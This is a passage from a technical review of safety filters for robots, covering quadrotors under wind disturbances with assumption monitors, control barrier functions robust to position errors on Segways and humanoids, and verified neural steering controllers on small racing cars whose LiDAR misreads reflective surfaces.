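Suppose full thrust can accelerate a quadrotor upward at 4 m/s² in still air, and the disturbance bound is ±2 m/s². The worst downward push within that bound leaves only 2 m/s² of braking. A quadrotor falling at 1 m/s then needs 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 m to stop, so the safe set at that speed ends 0.25 m above the floor. If the real push is 3 m/s², only 1 m/s² of braking remains, and a quadrotor that starts braking at that height hits the floor at √(1 − 2 × 1 × 0.25), or about 0.7 m/s. If the push is 4 m/s² or more, full thrust cannot stop the fall from any height.

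When V reaches zero, the fallback takes over from the performance controller and applies the thrust that raises V fastest against the worst disturbance. A smaller correction would be enough if the disturbance bound is correct, but Fisac and colleagues preferred the largest one because it leaves more margin if the bound is wrong.

They first tried this on a larger quadrotor, a Pelican, with a bound of ±1.5 m/s². Its task was to alternate between altitudes of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The learning program started with all its weights at zero, so it commanded no thrust and the quadrotor dropped. At the edge of the safe set the fallback commanded full thrust, and the quadrotor ended up hovering just above the floor. For a while control switched rapidly between the two controllers, which slowed the learning because interrupted attempts provide little information about the learned controller. After about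 a minute the quadrotor roughly followed its target, and it never crashed.

### The fan

For the wind test, the team used a Hummingbird, which is lighter and more sensitive to wind, and widened the bound to ±2 m/s². The quadrotor followed a slow up-and-down path. About 45 s into the flight, they switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upward at the quadrotor, so its effect grew as the quadrotor descended.

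Without an assumption monitor, the quadrotor flew down into the airflow and struck the ground several times, and did so again the next time its path led there. With a monitor, the system detected the mismatch near the floor, the fallback took over, and the quadrotor stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight. Both flights used the same model, fallback and safe set, and the team never recomputed the safe set. So the monitor explains the difference, although Fisac and colleagues show only one flight of each kind.

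A bound of ±2 m/s² was generous for the model's errors in still air, but the fan blew mostly sideways, and the model doesn't include sideways motion. To hold its position, the quadrotor had to tilt so that part of its thrust pointed sideways. The controllers for tilt and sideways position therefore used more of the motors' capacity, which affected the vertical motion as an additional force. Tilting requires running some rotors slower than others, which reduces lift when the fallback commands full thrust from all of them. The loss was therefore probably worst when the fallback most needed lift. More test flights in still air would not have revealed these effects.

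### How the monitor works

A monitor can help because the disturbance bound does not have to be correct everywhere. If it is correct in every state where V equals some value α, and the quadrotor is currently at a higher V, the fallback can keep V from falling below α, even if the bound is wrong closer to the floor. For example, a wind confined to the lowest 20 cm of the room is harmless if the fallback takes over before V drops to 0.2 m. The plain switching rule waits until V = 0, when the quadrotor is already in the wind.

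The monitor's job is to trigger the fallback earlier. It works as follows:

1. It measures the quadrotor's actual acceleration and subtracts the acceleration that the model predicts. The remainder is a noisy measurement of d at the current state.
2. It feeds these measurements into a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function. For every state, the Gaussian process gives a normal distribution for d, which is narrow near states with measurements and wide far from them.
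3. It calculates λ(x), the probability that d(x) lies within the bound used to compute V.
4. If λ(x) falls to a threshold λ₀ or below, the fallback takes over, even if V is still positive.
5. If λ(x) rises above λ₀ again and V is positive, the performance controller gets control back.

With m and s for the mean and standard deviation of the updated distribution, and a bound from d₋ to d₊, the probability is

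λ(x) = Φ((d₊ − m)/s) − Φ((d₋ − m)/s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Take a bound of ±2 m/s² that initially contains d with 95% probability, which makes s about 1.02 m/s². If new measurements move the mean from 0 to 1 m/s² and s stays the same, λ drops from 0.95 to 0.83. At a mean of 1.5 m/s² it is 0.69, and at 2 m/s² it is 0.5. With λ₀ = 0.7, the fallback would take over when the mean reaches about 1.5 m/s², before the estimated disturbance leaves the bound. A threshold close to 0.95 would trigger it after minor deviations, and a low one might wait too long.

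The guarantee is only local. At the moment the fallback acts, it keeps V from decreasing with a probability of at least λ(x), but the guarantee doesn't cover the states the quadrotor will reach next, where the wind may be stronger. Fisac and colleagues also derived a global version, which calculates the probability that the bound is correct everywhere along at least one level of V between zero and the current value. That would support a guarantee for all future time, but it requires joint probabilities over many states, and the numerical methods they had could handle only about 25. They flew with the local version and describe it as a useful heuristic.

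The fan's position also helped. After the monitor flagged the bound as doubtful, the fallback still used the V computed with it. Near the floor, raising V means climbing, which took the quadrotor out of the airflow. If the wind had filled the whole room, the monitor would have detected it just as well, but the fallback could not have flown the quadrotor out of it.

### A bound learned from ten seconds of data

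In an earlier test, the bound was wrong for another reason. The Pelican again started with ±1.5 m/s², but this time the system could replace that bound with one learned in flight. At each state, the new bound was the Gaussian process's 95% probability interval for d.

The first update used 10 s of flight data and took about 2 s to compute. This was too little data, so the resulting safe set was too large. Soon after the switch, the measured disturbances began to approach the edge of the new bound. The monitor's confidence fell, and the fallback took over several times and kept the quadrotor away from the floor. A second update, from 20 s of data, gave a safe set larger than the original but smaller than the one from the first update. The monitor did not intervene after that.

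The quadrotor never left the safe set that the system eventually settled on, even though nobody had computed that set yet. So besides handling the unexpected fan, the monitor let the system try an estimate that might be too optimistic and abandon it when the data contradicted it. Without a monitor, each update would have had to be conservative.

### Updating the safe set faster

A monitor protects the quadrotor by keeping it away from places where the bound is doubtful. Before the quadrotor can return there, the system needs a new bound and a new safe set. Fisac and colleagues note that the computation can take seconds or minutes, and sometimes has to happen offline.

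In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) sped up the reachability computation in three ways. They started each computation from the previous V instead of from l, solved the problem on a coarse grid before moving to a finer one, and split a large model into smaller parts that do not influence each other. With 50 grid points per state variable, splitting a ten-state quadrotor model into two four-state parts and one two-state part reduces the total from about 10¹⁷ grid points to about 12.5 million.

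| Model and situation | Without the new methods | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, wind unchanged | 2.60 s on average | 0.13 s on average |
| Two states, after the wind starts | 2.43 s | 0.71 s |
| Ten states, one update computed on its own | 3.1 hours (already split into parts) | 2 minutes |

All these times come from a laptop, and the flights were simulated. The twentyfold gain in the first row applies to routine updates of the two-state model, when the disturbance has not changed and the old V is almost right. After the wind changed, the gain was a little over threefold. In the ten-state simulation, with the other programs running, an update took 206.6 s on average. A quadrotor can cross a room many times in 206.6 s, so during the update it has to stay in a smaller set where the old bound still seems to hold.

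Even computing V three times faster made little difference to the simulated flight, because the system spent most of the waiting time collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process.

The simulated wind was also easier to handle than the Berkeley fan. Herbert and colleagues modeled it as a purely vertical push with a mean of up to 3 m/s² near the ground, while the initial disturbance bound was ±0.3 m/s². The update showed that the wind pushed the quadrotor away from the floor, and the new safe set let it descend again. The real fan disturbed the quadrotor through the coupling between sideways and vertical control, which this simulation leaves out. Their ten-state model does include sideways motion, but it can be split into parts only because it treats vertical motion as independent of tilt. Lift lost to tilting would still act as an unmodeled disturbance.

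Computing V is now much faster. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) use a workstation graphics processor to solve two-state problems with wind in 7 to 14 ms, and a four-state problem in 16 ms on a coarse grid or 0.22 s on a finer one. Their closed-loop test was a simulation that assigned drones to wildfires under a known wind. For a quadrotor with a two-state model, the remaining delay is mostly the time needed to estimate the wind.

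A shorter memory can reduce that delay. The filter in *LBA-CBF* (2026) compares the last three time steps with the predictions for 250,000 candidate wind forces and uses the best-fitting force. It kept a real quadrotor safe with a swinging payload, whose pull keeps changing. The candidates cover only forces up to 0.1 or 0.2 N in each direction, depending on the experiment, so this filter also assumes a disturbance bound.

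An up-to-date wind bound can be wrong a moment later if the quadrotor is flying toward stronger wind. *From Space to Time* (Tonkens, Yip and colleagues, 2025) simulates a quadrotor descending between buildings, where the wind strengthens toward the street. The quadrotor measured the wind four times a second and adjusted its controls 40 times a second. A filter that switched between precomputed safe sets according to the latest measurement violated safety in 96% of 50 runs. A filter designed for the maximum wind everywhere never violated it, but the quadrotor often stayed in the region where it started.

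Their own filter also estimates how fast the wind is increasing along the drone's path and assumes that the increase will continue. It lets the drone go on only while it could still get back to a refuge, here the open air above the buildings, before the wind reaches its maximum. This reduced violations to 2%, and the drone came closer to its goals than with either of the other filters. When a neural network approximated the value function, violations rose to 34%, many of them outside the windy areas. In a test with real drones, the team added artificial disturbances to the position readings instead of using a fan. The drone crashed in four of five flights with the switching filter and in none with the new one. The method requires a known maximum wind and good estimates of how the wind changes along the path. Switching on a fan in front of a hovering drone would break the assumption that the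 wind changes gradually.

### Sampled disturbances

Solving the reachability game takes so much computation because it has to consider every possible disturbance in every state. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) replaces the game with a limited number of simulations. Its robust policy CBF starts from any fixed fallback policy. At each control step, the computer simulates this policy from the current state under a set of random disturbance sequences, all within the bound, and records how close each trajectory comes to a forbidden state. The worst result is the value of the barrier function, which the usual CBF filter then uses. The method doesn't need a grid, so it also runs on a simulated F-16 fighter with 16 state variables. Engineers can change the bound between flights without recomputing or retraining anything.

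On a small Crazyflie quadcopter, the filter ran 100 times a second and simulated 64 disturbance sequences, each 5 s long. It again used a simple model in which the command sets the acceleration, and it treated all model error as a disturbance. Knoedler and colleagues generated six random flight paths and placed a round obstacle where each path was densest. With α = 5, the robust filter never collided, while the same filter without simulated disturbances collided every time. The robust filter also stayed safe at every other α they tried. The non-robust filter could avoid the obstacle if α was small enough, but finding such a value takes trial and error.

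The benefit was smaller on a simulated one-fifth-scale race car. The car crashed in 80% of runs without a filter, 12% with the non-robust filter and 9% with the robust one.

A disturbance can defeat this filter in more ways than it can defeat the full game. It can exceed the bound, as the fan did. It can also stay within the bound but follow a harmful pattern that is not among the 64 samples, or cause a failure after the simulations end. In an undisturbed simulation of a Segway with a 5 s horizon, the filter accepted states from which it could no longer prevent a failure. A 10 s horizon solved the problem.

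### A budget for the total disturbance

All the filters so far assume a limit on the disturbance at each moment, as do margins from input-to-state safety like the truck's. A single gust above that limit voids the guarantee, even if it ends before it moves the quadrotor far. Raising the limit to cover the gust makes the filter much more conservative, because it must then keep the quadrotor safe even if the gust never ends.

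*LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) instead limits the disturbance's total effort, meaning its size added up over time. For each state x, J(x) is the smallest total effort that could drive the plant into failure while a fixed fallback policy is in control. A robot close to a wall but moving away from it has a high J, because only a large effort could turn it around. The designer picks a budget B. The performance controller may act while J(x) is above B, and otherwise the fallback takes over. If J(x) ≥ B at the start and the total effort stays below B, the plant cannot fail.

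To prove this, suppose the plant fails. J is zero at the failure and was at least B at the start, so there is a last moment at which J equals B. The fallback is in control from that moment until the failure. By the definition of J, the disturbance must have used at least B during that stretch alone, which contradicts the assumption.

A peak bound and a budget fail in opposite situations. A gust of 6 m/s² that lasts 0.2 s breaks a peak bound of 2 m/s² at once, but uses only 1.2 m/s of a 1.5 m/s budget. A steady breeze of 0.5 m/s² stays well below the peak bound but uses up the same budget in 3 s, after which the theorem's guarantee no longer holds. The fan, which kept blowing near the floor, was more like the breeze. In practice the switching filter may last longer than the theorem guarantees, because a failure requires an effort of at least B after the fallback's final takeover, not counting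 any effort before it.

To illustrate the difference, So and colleagues simulated a simple system with short, strong disturbances. Filters with a peak bound allowed collisions, and theirs did not. The test favored theirs, because the disturbances stayed within the budget but exceeded the peak bounds. The other tests are more informative because neither kind of filter had been fitted to the disturbance. In those tests, the peak-bounded filter was a neural network trained against a simulated adversary.

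- In a simulated crowd, five agents moved faster than the robot, and an adversary briefly pushed them toward it. Small peak bounds led to collisions, and large ones kept the robot from finishing. The effort-based filter achieved a better combination of safety and completed runs than any peak bound they tried.
- Six simulated vehicles swapped positions while their accelerations lagged behind the commands, much as the truck's did. At moderate lag the peak-bounded filter was competitive, but at larger lag it became much worse.
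- A real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, walked between waypoints while a small drone randomly turned toward it. The effort-based filter had the best safety rate and ended closest to the last waypoint, with the peak-bounded filter second.

Because nobody can compute J exactly for systems of this size, So and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate it. They caution that the guarantee holds for the exact J but not necessarily for the learned one. If a network overestimates J, the fallback takes over too late, even when the disturbance stays within the assumed limit.

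## A Segway that misjudges its position

The truck and the quadrotor had accurate position readings but moved in ways that their models did not predict. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which the model was adequate but the position estimate was wrong. A CBF filter computes h at the estimated state, so if the estimate lies deeper inside the safe set than the machine does, the filter intervenes too late, even though its calculation is correct.

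The machine was a modified Ninebot E+ Segway that had to stop before a line 2 m from the origin, so h = 2 − x. To brake, a Segway must first lean back, and to lean back it must roll its wheels forward. The filter therefore contained a backup controller that brings the Segway upright. At every step, the filter simulated this controller for one second and accepted a command only if the Segway could still stay behind the line and end up balanced.

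The simulation subtracted a constant 0.4 m from the Segway's true position. At a true position of 1.9 m, the filter therefore computes h for 1.5 m and gets 0.5 m instead of 0.1 m. It keeps the estimate below 2 m, which allows the true position to reach 2.4 m. With a performance controller that commanded a steady 1 m/s, the Segway left the safe set after 3 s.

Outdoors, the team drove the real Segway at 1 m/s toward a wall of yellow boxes. Camera software estimated its position from images and motion sensing. With the standard filter, the estimated position stayed safe, but the true position crossed the safety boundary after 6.7 s. A measurement-robust filter, designed for errors of up to 0.4 m, kept both positions safe, outdoors and in simulation. The paper shows one run of each kind.

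The team took the true outdoor position from the Segway's own wheel sensors, which had closely matched a motion-capture system in short trials. An assumption monitor could therefore have detected the camera's error by comparing it with the wheel sensors, and raised an alarm, at least on runs this short.

### A condition that covers every possible state

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) had introduced the measurement-robust condition a year earlier, in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. The filter needs the CBF condition to hold at the true state x, but it has only an estimate x̂ and a bound ε on the distance between the two. It can still bound the error in each term of the condition if that term does not change too steeply. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at two states differ by at most L times the distance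 between them. Moving from x̂ to x can therefore lower

- L_f h by at most L₁ε,
- α(h) by at most L₂ε,
- L_g h · u by at most L₃ε‖u‖,

where L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the Lipschitz constants of L_f h, α(h) and L_g h. The filter adds up these losses and demands them as extra margin at the estimate:

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂) · u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ (L₁ + L₂)ε + L₃ε‖u‖.

Any action that satisfies this condition also satisfies the ordinary condition at the true state, as long as the true state is within ε of the estimate. When ε = 0, the two conditions are the same.

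A Segway moves the same way wherever it stands, so the team could have allowed for the position error simply by drawing the line 40 cm earlier. The general condition is needed when the error affects a quantity that enters the equations of motion, such as the pitch angle. Dean and colleagues also simulated that case, subtracting 0.2 rad (about 11 degrees) from the measured pitch of a Segway that had to stay nearly upright. The Segway left its safe set with the standard filter but stayed inside with the robust one.

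In a second test, a model trained on 800 labeled pictures estimated position and pitch from simulated camera images. The robust filter again kept the Segway safe and the standard one did not. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, just above the filter's assumed bound of 0.2, so the theorem did not strictly cover the run.

The guarantee also depends on the Lipschitz constants. In both papers, the teams estimated constants by sampling states and taking the steepest slope they found. A steeper slope between the samples would make the margin too small.

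### When braking harder stops helping

The last term of the condition, L₃ε‖u‖, grows with the size of the action because an error in L_g h, which describes how strongly the action affects h, matters more when the action is large. If ‖L_g h(x̂)‖ is smaller than L₃ε, any action could push h the wrong way, and a stronger action makes the condition harder to satisfy.

For example, the car from the first section has h = d − v²/16 and k = 1 per second, and each m/s² of braking raises dh/dt by v/8. If its speed never exceeds 20 m/s and the combined error in distance and speed is at most 1 (in meters and meters per second), then L₁ = 1, L₂ ≈ 2.7 and L₃ = 1/8.

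At an estimated 10 m/s, each m/s² of braking adds 1.25 to the left side of the condition and 0.125 to the right. At an estimated 1 m/s, it adds 0.125 to both, so braking has no effect on whether the condition holds. At an estimated 0.5 m/s, full braking makes the condition harder to satisfy, because the car might actually be rolling backward at 0.5 m/s, and a backward force would then speed it up.

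At an estimated 1 m/s, the condition reduces to −1 + h ≥ 3.7, however hard the car brakes. The car must be at least 4.75 m from the obstacle, so at 4 m the filter's problem has no solution. The car is in no danger there, because even if the speed and distance readings are off by 1 m/s and 1 m, it is moving at 2 m/s, 3 m from the obstacle, and can stop in 25 cm. The filter fails because L₂ has to hold at every speed up to 20 m/s. For a car moving this slowly, a value of about 1 would be enough instead of 2.7, and the problem would have a solution.

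Dean and colleagues derive the largest error for which a solution is certain to exist, if the actuators have no limits:

ε < max{ ‖L_g h‖/L₃, (L_f h + α(h))/(L₁ + L₂) }.

If ε is below the first quantity, a strong enough action satisfies the condition, and if ε is below the second, taking no action also satisfies it. The paper suggests using this limit to plan the training of a vision system, with more images from states where the filter tolerates little error.

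### When no action satisfies the condition

A filter that has no solution fails differently from one that uses a wrong position, and the remedy depends on why there is no solution. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) distinguishes infeasibility caused by how the designer represented the safe set from intrinsic infeasibility, where even maximum braking cannot prevent a violation. The slow car is an example of the first kind, and a better h or tighter constants would help. When a car is already too close to stop, the remedy is a smaller safe set rather than a retuned filter.

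Humanoid robots run into both kinds often. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (Chen, Sun and Liu, 2025) models a Unitree G1 with 19 collision volumes, which produces more than 200 simultaneous constraints near clutter. In some situations no safe motion exists, as when an obstacle approaches a robot that has no room to move. In others a safe motion exists, but the constraints contradict each other. For example, one constraint requires a wrist between two close shelves to move up and another requires it to move down, although it could slide out sideways. The arm's posture can also make the constraints impossible to satisfy, because the speed at which a hand can retreat depends on how far the arm is extended.

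The software still has to send a command. The crudest filter in Chen and colleagues' comparison sends the performance controller's command unchanged, which leaves the robot unprotected just when the constraints are hardest to meet. This led to collisions in simulation.

A more common approach, often used in predictive filters, is to add slack variables that allow constraint violations but penalize them heavily. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) uses them for uncrewed boats that wind and currents push closer together than the model predicts. The filter relaxes only the constraints that cause the conflict, and the heavy penalty makes the boat move away from its neighbor as fast as it can. But as *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out, an action found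 this way need not be safe.

The price of slack also needs tuning. If it is too low, the filter accepts a large violation in order to stay close to the performance controller's command. Chen and colleagues avoid this trade-off by solving two problems in sequence:

1. Find the smallest total relaxation that makes the constraints solvable.
2. Among the actions that this relaxation permits, choose the one closest to the proposed command.

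A comparison on eight simulated tasks tested this two-step method against ordinary slack with 54 different penalties. With a well-chosen penalty, ordinary slack did about as well, but the best penalty differed from task to task. The two-step method reached a similarly good balance on all eight without tuning. It still treats all constraints as equally important unless the designer sets weights, so by default a scraped forearm counts as much as a blow from a powerful joint.

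Counting infeasible problems can mislead when comparing filters. In these simulations, the crude filter often seemed to run into fewer of them than the better filters did, because the simulated obstacles were not solid. An unprotected arm swung through them into free space, where the constraints were easy to satisfy. The better filters kept the arms close to the obstacles without touching them, so they continued to face hard problems.

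### Recovery from outside the safe set

If a plant leaves its safe set, a CBF filter drives it back toward the set, as long as a permitted action satisfies the CBF condition. If none does, *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) suggests slack variables, which let the filter attempt a recovery anyway. Neither helps when the filter's position estimate is wrong. When the simulated Segway had reached 2.1 m, its filter computed h = 0.3 m, which indicated that the Segway was still inside the safe set, so nothing triggered a recovery.

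In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) offer a firmer guarantee for linear models with convex constraints and a correctly measured state. They build h from a set Ω chosen so that, once the state is in Ω, permitted controls can keep it there. Let γ(x) be the factor by which Ω must be scaled for x to lie on its boundary. Then h(x) = 1 − γ(x), which is 1 at the center, 0 on the boundary and negative outside.

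To guarantee recovery, the designer computes a larger set that remains invariant under an invented disturbance, then shrinks it to get Ω. Ω must still contain every state that the disturbance, at its worst, could not push out of the larger set. From anywhere in the larger set, some permitted action keeps the plant inside despite the disturbance. Without the disturbance, the same action takes the plant into Ω. The filter's problem therefore always has a solution in the larger set, and the filter can bring the plant back gradually.

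The larger set must lie within the plant's real limits, so the theorem covers a plant that has strayed into the buffer between Ω and the larger set, but not one that has already exceeded those limits. A wider buffer also shrinks the certified set and makes the filter interfere more in normal operation. In a simulated chain of five pendulums, Ω was the larger set scaled by 0.9. Because the model has ten state variables, Ω kept only about a third of the larger set's volume (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

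The pendulums returned to Ω from outside even though the performance controller issued random commands. The team also ran the filter on a real electric motor, where each evaluation took at most 28 µs of the 150 µs available. The motor run did not test this recovery, because the motor's current controller kept the state inside Ω.

### Margin without a known error bound

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) aims to remove two weaknesses of the measurement-robust condition. The condition may have no solution even where the ordinary condition has one, and it gives no guarantee for a plant that starts outside the safe set. In a one-variable example that started slightly outside the set, the state grew without limit once the estimation error was large enough.

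Their alternative treats a wrong estimate as a wrong action. A controller that receives x̂ outputs a different command from the one it would output at x. If the difference is at most D, the plant experiences it as a disturbance of that size in the command, much like the truck's brake lag. The robustified filter requires

L_f h + L_g h · u ≥ −α(h) + γ₁‖L_g h‖ + γ₂‖L_g h‖².

With γ₁ = 0 and γ₂ = 1/ε₀, this is the truck's condition. The new term with γ₁ absorbs small errors completely: as long as D ≤ γ₁, the plant stays in its original safe set. For a larger D and α(h) = kh, the lowest value that h can settle at is

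−(D − γ₁)²/(4kγ₂).

For k = γ₂ = 1 and D = 1.5, the truck's version lets h fall to −0.56, while setting γ₁ = 1 limits the fall to −0.06. If the actuators have no limits, this filter has a solution whenever the ordinary CBF filter does. The designer can build it without an error bound but needs one to work out what it guarantees.

Raising γ₁ and γ₂ adds margin, but it also makes the controller react more sharply to small changes in the estimate, which increases D. Beyond some point, raising them further reduces the estimation error that the filter can tolerate.

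Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a robot in a corridor with walls at −1 and +1 and a reference path that swung out to −2 and +2. They corrupted the position estimate so that the robot always seemed safer than it was. The plain CBF filter already let the robot leave the safe set at an error level of 0.1. The truck's version also failed from 0.1 on, but its violations grew more slowly. With both terms, the robot stayed safe up to a threshold that depended on γ₁ and γ₂. But at γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and an error of only 0.1, it stayed near the middle of the corridor and did not follow even the safe parts of the reference path.

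In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the protection of a safety margin with less of the excess caution. They drove a tracked robot around two obstacles on a raised concrete platform. The robot estimated its position from a camera and motion sensors, and the error in that estimate changed along the way. Without a margin, the robot fell off the platform and tipped over after 24 s. With a fixed margin, it stayed on the platform but braked early and strayed far from its reference path.

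The team then tried a margin that shrinks as h grows, the same idea Alan and colleagues had used on the truck. It worked in simulation, where the error bound was constant, but the real robot violated the safety limit. The margin depended only on how close the robot seemed to be to an edge, and did not grow when the position estimate got worse.

Their own filter adjusts γ₁ and γ₂ at every step. It takes the current error bound from the position-estimation software, samples states within that bound, and calculates how much the command would change between them. It then picks the values that minimize the possible violation. These calculations took about 13 ms of a 20 ms control cycle. The robot stayed safe and, by the team's measure, deviated from its reference for 16.6 s, compared with 35.8 s with the fixed margin.

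The estimation software computed the error bound itself, as a 95% confidence interval. That interval does not necessarily include a constant offset like the Segway's 0.4 m. A small bound also cannot cover the error from a sensor that has failed outright, as a racing car's LiDAR (a laser distance sensor) and an airliner's sensor do in later cases.

### Noisy and late distances on a simulated humanoid

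Different filters work best for different kinds of measurement error. Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026) compared several filters on a simulated Unitree G1 in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*. They corrupted only the obstacle distances that the filters received. In one test they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.10, and in the other they delayed the distances by up to 10 simulation steps.

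With noise, the CBF filter and the related sublevel safe set method remained fairly stable. The safe set algorithm, which intervenes only once a safety index crosses its limit, also held up well. Sliding-mode control, which reacts as the robot nears a boundary, got moderately worse. The potential-field method, which pushes the robot away from obstacles, degraded most, with many more collisions even at low and medium noise.

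With delay, the order of the methods changed. The potential-field method had the fewest collisions, and the safe set algorithm had the most at the longest delays. The methods differed less than they did with noise.

The ranking also changed with the number of obstacles when the distances were accurate. With 15 obstacles, the CBF filter had the fewest time steps in collision, at 35. With 30 obstacles, sliding-mode control had 96, the CBF filter 106 and the potential-field method 646.

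These results are preliminary because they come from one benchmark task with few repetitions, as each full run took hours. Some runs also printed "No Solution" repeatedly. Ghosh and colleagues did not count how often, so it is unclear how many collisions happened because a filter acted on a wrong distance and how many because it found no action.

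## Small racing cars with verified controllers

The Segway's position error was a constant offset, small enough for a fixed margin to cover. A laser scanner's error can be far larger when its beam hits a shiny surface. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem in *Case Study* with the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car. They trained neural networks to steer the car around a corner, proved most of them safe in a model of the corridor, and then tested them in a real one.

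These networks were primary controllers rather than fallbacks, and each drove the car with no safety filter to correct it. But the proof, like a fallback's certificate, depends on a model of the car and its sensor, and the assumption about the sensor did not hold in the real corridor.

### The proof and its LiDAR model

The car's LiDAR sends out a fan of 1,081 laser rays and measures how far each one travels before it hits something. In the model, a ray at an angle a from the perpendicular to a wall d meters away gives a reading of d/cos a, up to a maximum of 5 m. The network received 21 of these readings ten times a second and set the steering angle. A constant throttle gave the car a top speed of about 2.4 m/s.

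The program Verisig took a set of possible starting positions and calculated every reading, steering command and new position that could follow over 7 s. It had to show that the car never came within 0.3 m of a wall. The calculated sets are always slightly too large, and the excess grows quickly when rays are nearly parallel to a wall. If the wall is 1 m away, a ray 75 degrees from the perpendicular is 3.86 m long, and turning the car by one degree can lengthen it by 27 cm. The team therefore divided the 20 cm range of starting positions into slices of 0.5 cm or less and verified each one separately.

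Ten of the twelve networks passed. The method could not handle larger scans. With 41 rays, two of the 100 slices for one small network were still unfinished after 24 hours, and no network with 61 rays passed.

### Reflective surfaces

Ivanov and colleagues tested the networks in a corridor with the same dimensions as the one in the model. They drove the car ten times with each network while most of the reflective surfaces were covered, and ten times with the corridor unmodified. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall. The networks were trained with either DDPG or its more stable successor, TD3, and had two layers of 64 or 128 neurons each.

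| Networks (three of each kind) | Proved safe in the model | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons | 2 | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons | 2 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3, 64 neurons | 3 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3, 128 neurons | 3 | 27 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Total | 10 | 109 of 120 | 72 of 120 |

Uncovering the surfaces raised the number of crashes from 11 to 48. (The preprint, *Case Study* (2019), lists 9 safe runs instead of 5 for one of the TD3 networks in the uncovered corridor, which would make the total 76.)

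The team concluded that verification correlates strongly with safe behavior when the environment resembles the model, but their counts support a narrower claim. In the covered corridor, the ten networks with a proof were safe in 90 of 100 runs, and the two without one were safe in 19 of 20. In the uncovered corridor, the training algorithm mattered a great deal, but the proof made no visible difference. The four verified DDPG networks were safe there in 14 of 40 runs, and the two unverified DDPG networks in 8 of 20.

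When the car stood still in a known position, the LiDAR model's predictions were within 5 cm for more than 90% of the rays that returned to the scanner. But when a surface reflects a ray away from the scanner, the reading is the same as if there were nothing in that direction. A wall 1 m away can then appear as 5 m of open space. The 0.3 m of clearance in the proof could not protect against a 4 m error.

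The measurement error depends on the surface and on the angle of the ray, so it isn't random. It can affect several rays at once and recur each time the car reaches the same place, and it always makes the corridor look more open than it is. A filter could in principle use 4 m as its bound on this error, but it would then allow the car to drive down the middle only if the corridor were more than 8 m wide.

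Any certificate that includes a sensor model has this weakness, whichever controller it covers. A fallback that locates walls with the same LiDAR would steer by the same false openings. If the monitor also uses that LiDAR, it may not switch to the fallback at all.

### Reproducing the fault

Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five random rays near the corner. With those rays deleted, four of the verified networks were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. On the real car, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten uncovered runs each.

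Although the team knew about the fault, they could not train a network to handle it. They varied the starting conditions and added measurement noise, both standard ways to prepare a simulated controller for reality, but neither training algorithm produced a robust network. They attribute this to the large jump between a reflected and a normal reading. One remedy they suggest is a network with memory, which could predict what a missing ray should have shown.

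In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) used the recordings of these drives to learn where the reflections occur. They trained a classifier to predict, from the car's position and the ideal scan, whether each ray goes missing. If a ray does, the model replaces its reading with the maximum range. An ordinary neural network would model this fault poorly because its output is continuous, so it would also produce the readings between 1 m and 5 m that never occur. They also trained a second network, the denoiser, to turn a faulty scan back into an ideal one.

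With both networks in place, Verisig proved that one of the original TD3 controllers takes the corner safely despite the modeled reflections. The proof required 8,236 slices, averaging three hours each, compared with 40 slices in the original proof for that controller.

The new proof depends on how well the classifier matches the corridor. The version used in the proof got every ray right in 87% of the scans, but it was tested on the same 115 drives it was trained on, because there were too few to set some aside. Without the denoiser, three controllers were safe in 88%, 92% and 98% of simulated runs, compared with 80%, 90% and 90% on the real car. A fourth was safe in 29% of simulated runs but had crashed in all ten real ones. If 29% were the true rate, ten crashes in a row would happen about 3% of the time, so the model probably still leaves out some of what made this controller crash. Waite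 and colleagues did not drive the car again with the denoiser, and a corridor with different surfaces would need new recordings.

### Switching by prediction

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues put a Simplex architecture on the same kind of car in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*. They did not try to verify the learned controller. Twenty times a second, their monitor calculates where the car could be during the next 1.0 s if it keeps its current command, and checks whether any of those positions touches an obstacle or the edge of the track.

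The monitor has 25 ms for this calculation. It proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the second into ten steps and encloses all the states that the car could reach during each step in a box.
2. If no box touches anything, the command is safe according to the model.
3. If a box does touch something, the cause may be a real danger or just an oversized box.
4. In either case, if time remains, the monitor halves the step length and starts again, which gives tighter boxes.

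If the danger remains, a gap-following program takes over and searches for a clear path past obstacles. The learned controller resumes control only after 25 safe checks, or 1.25 s.

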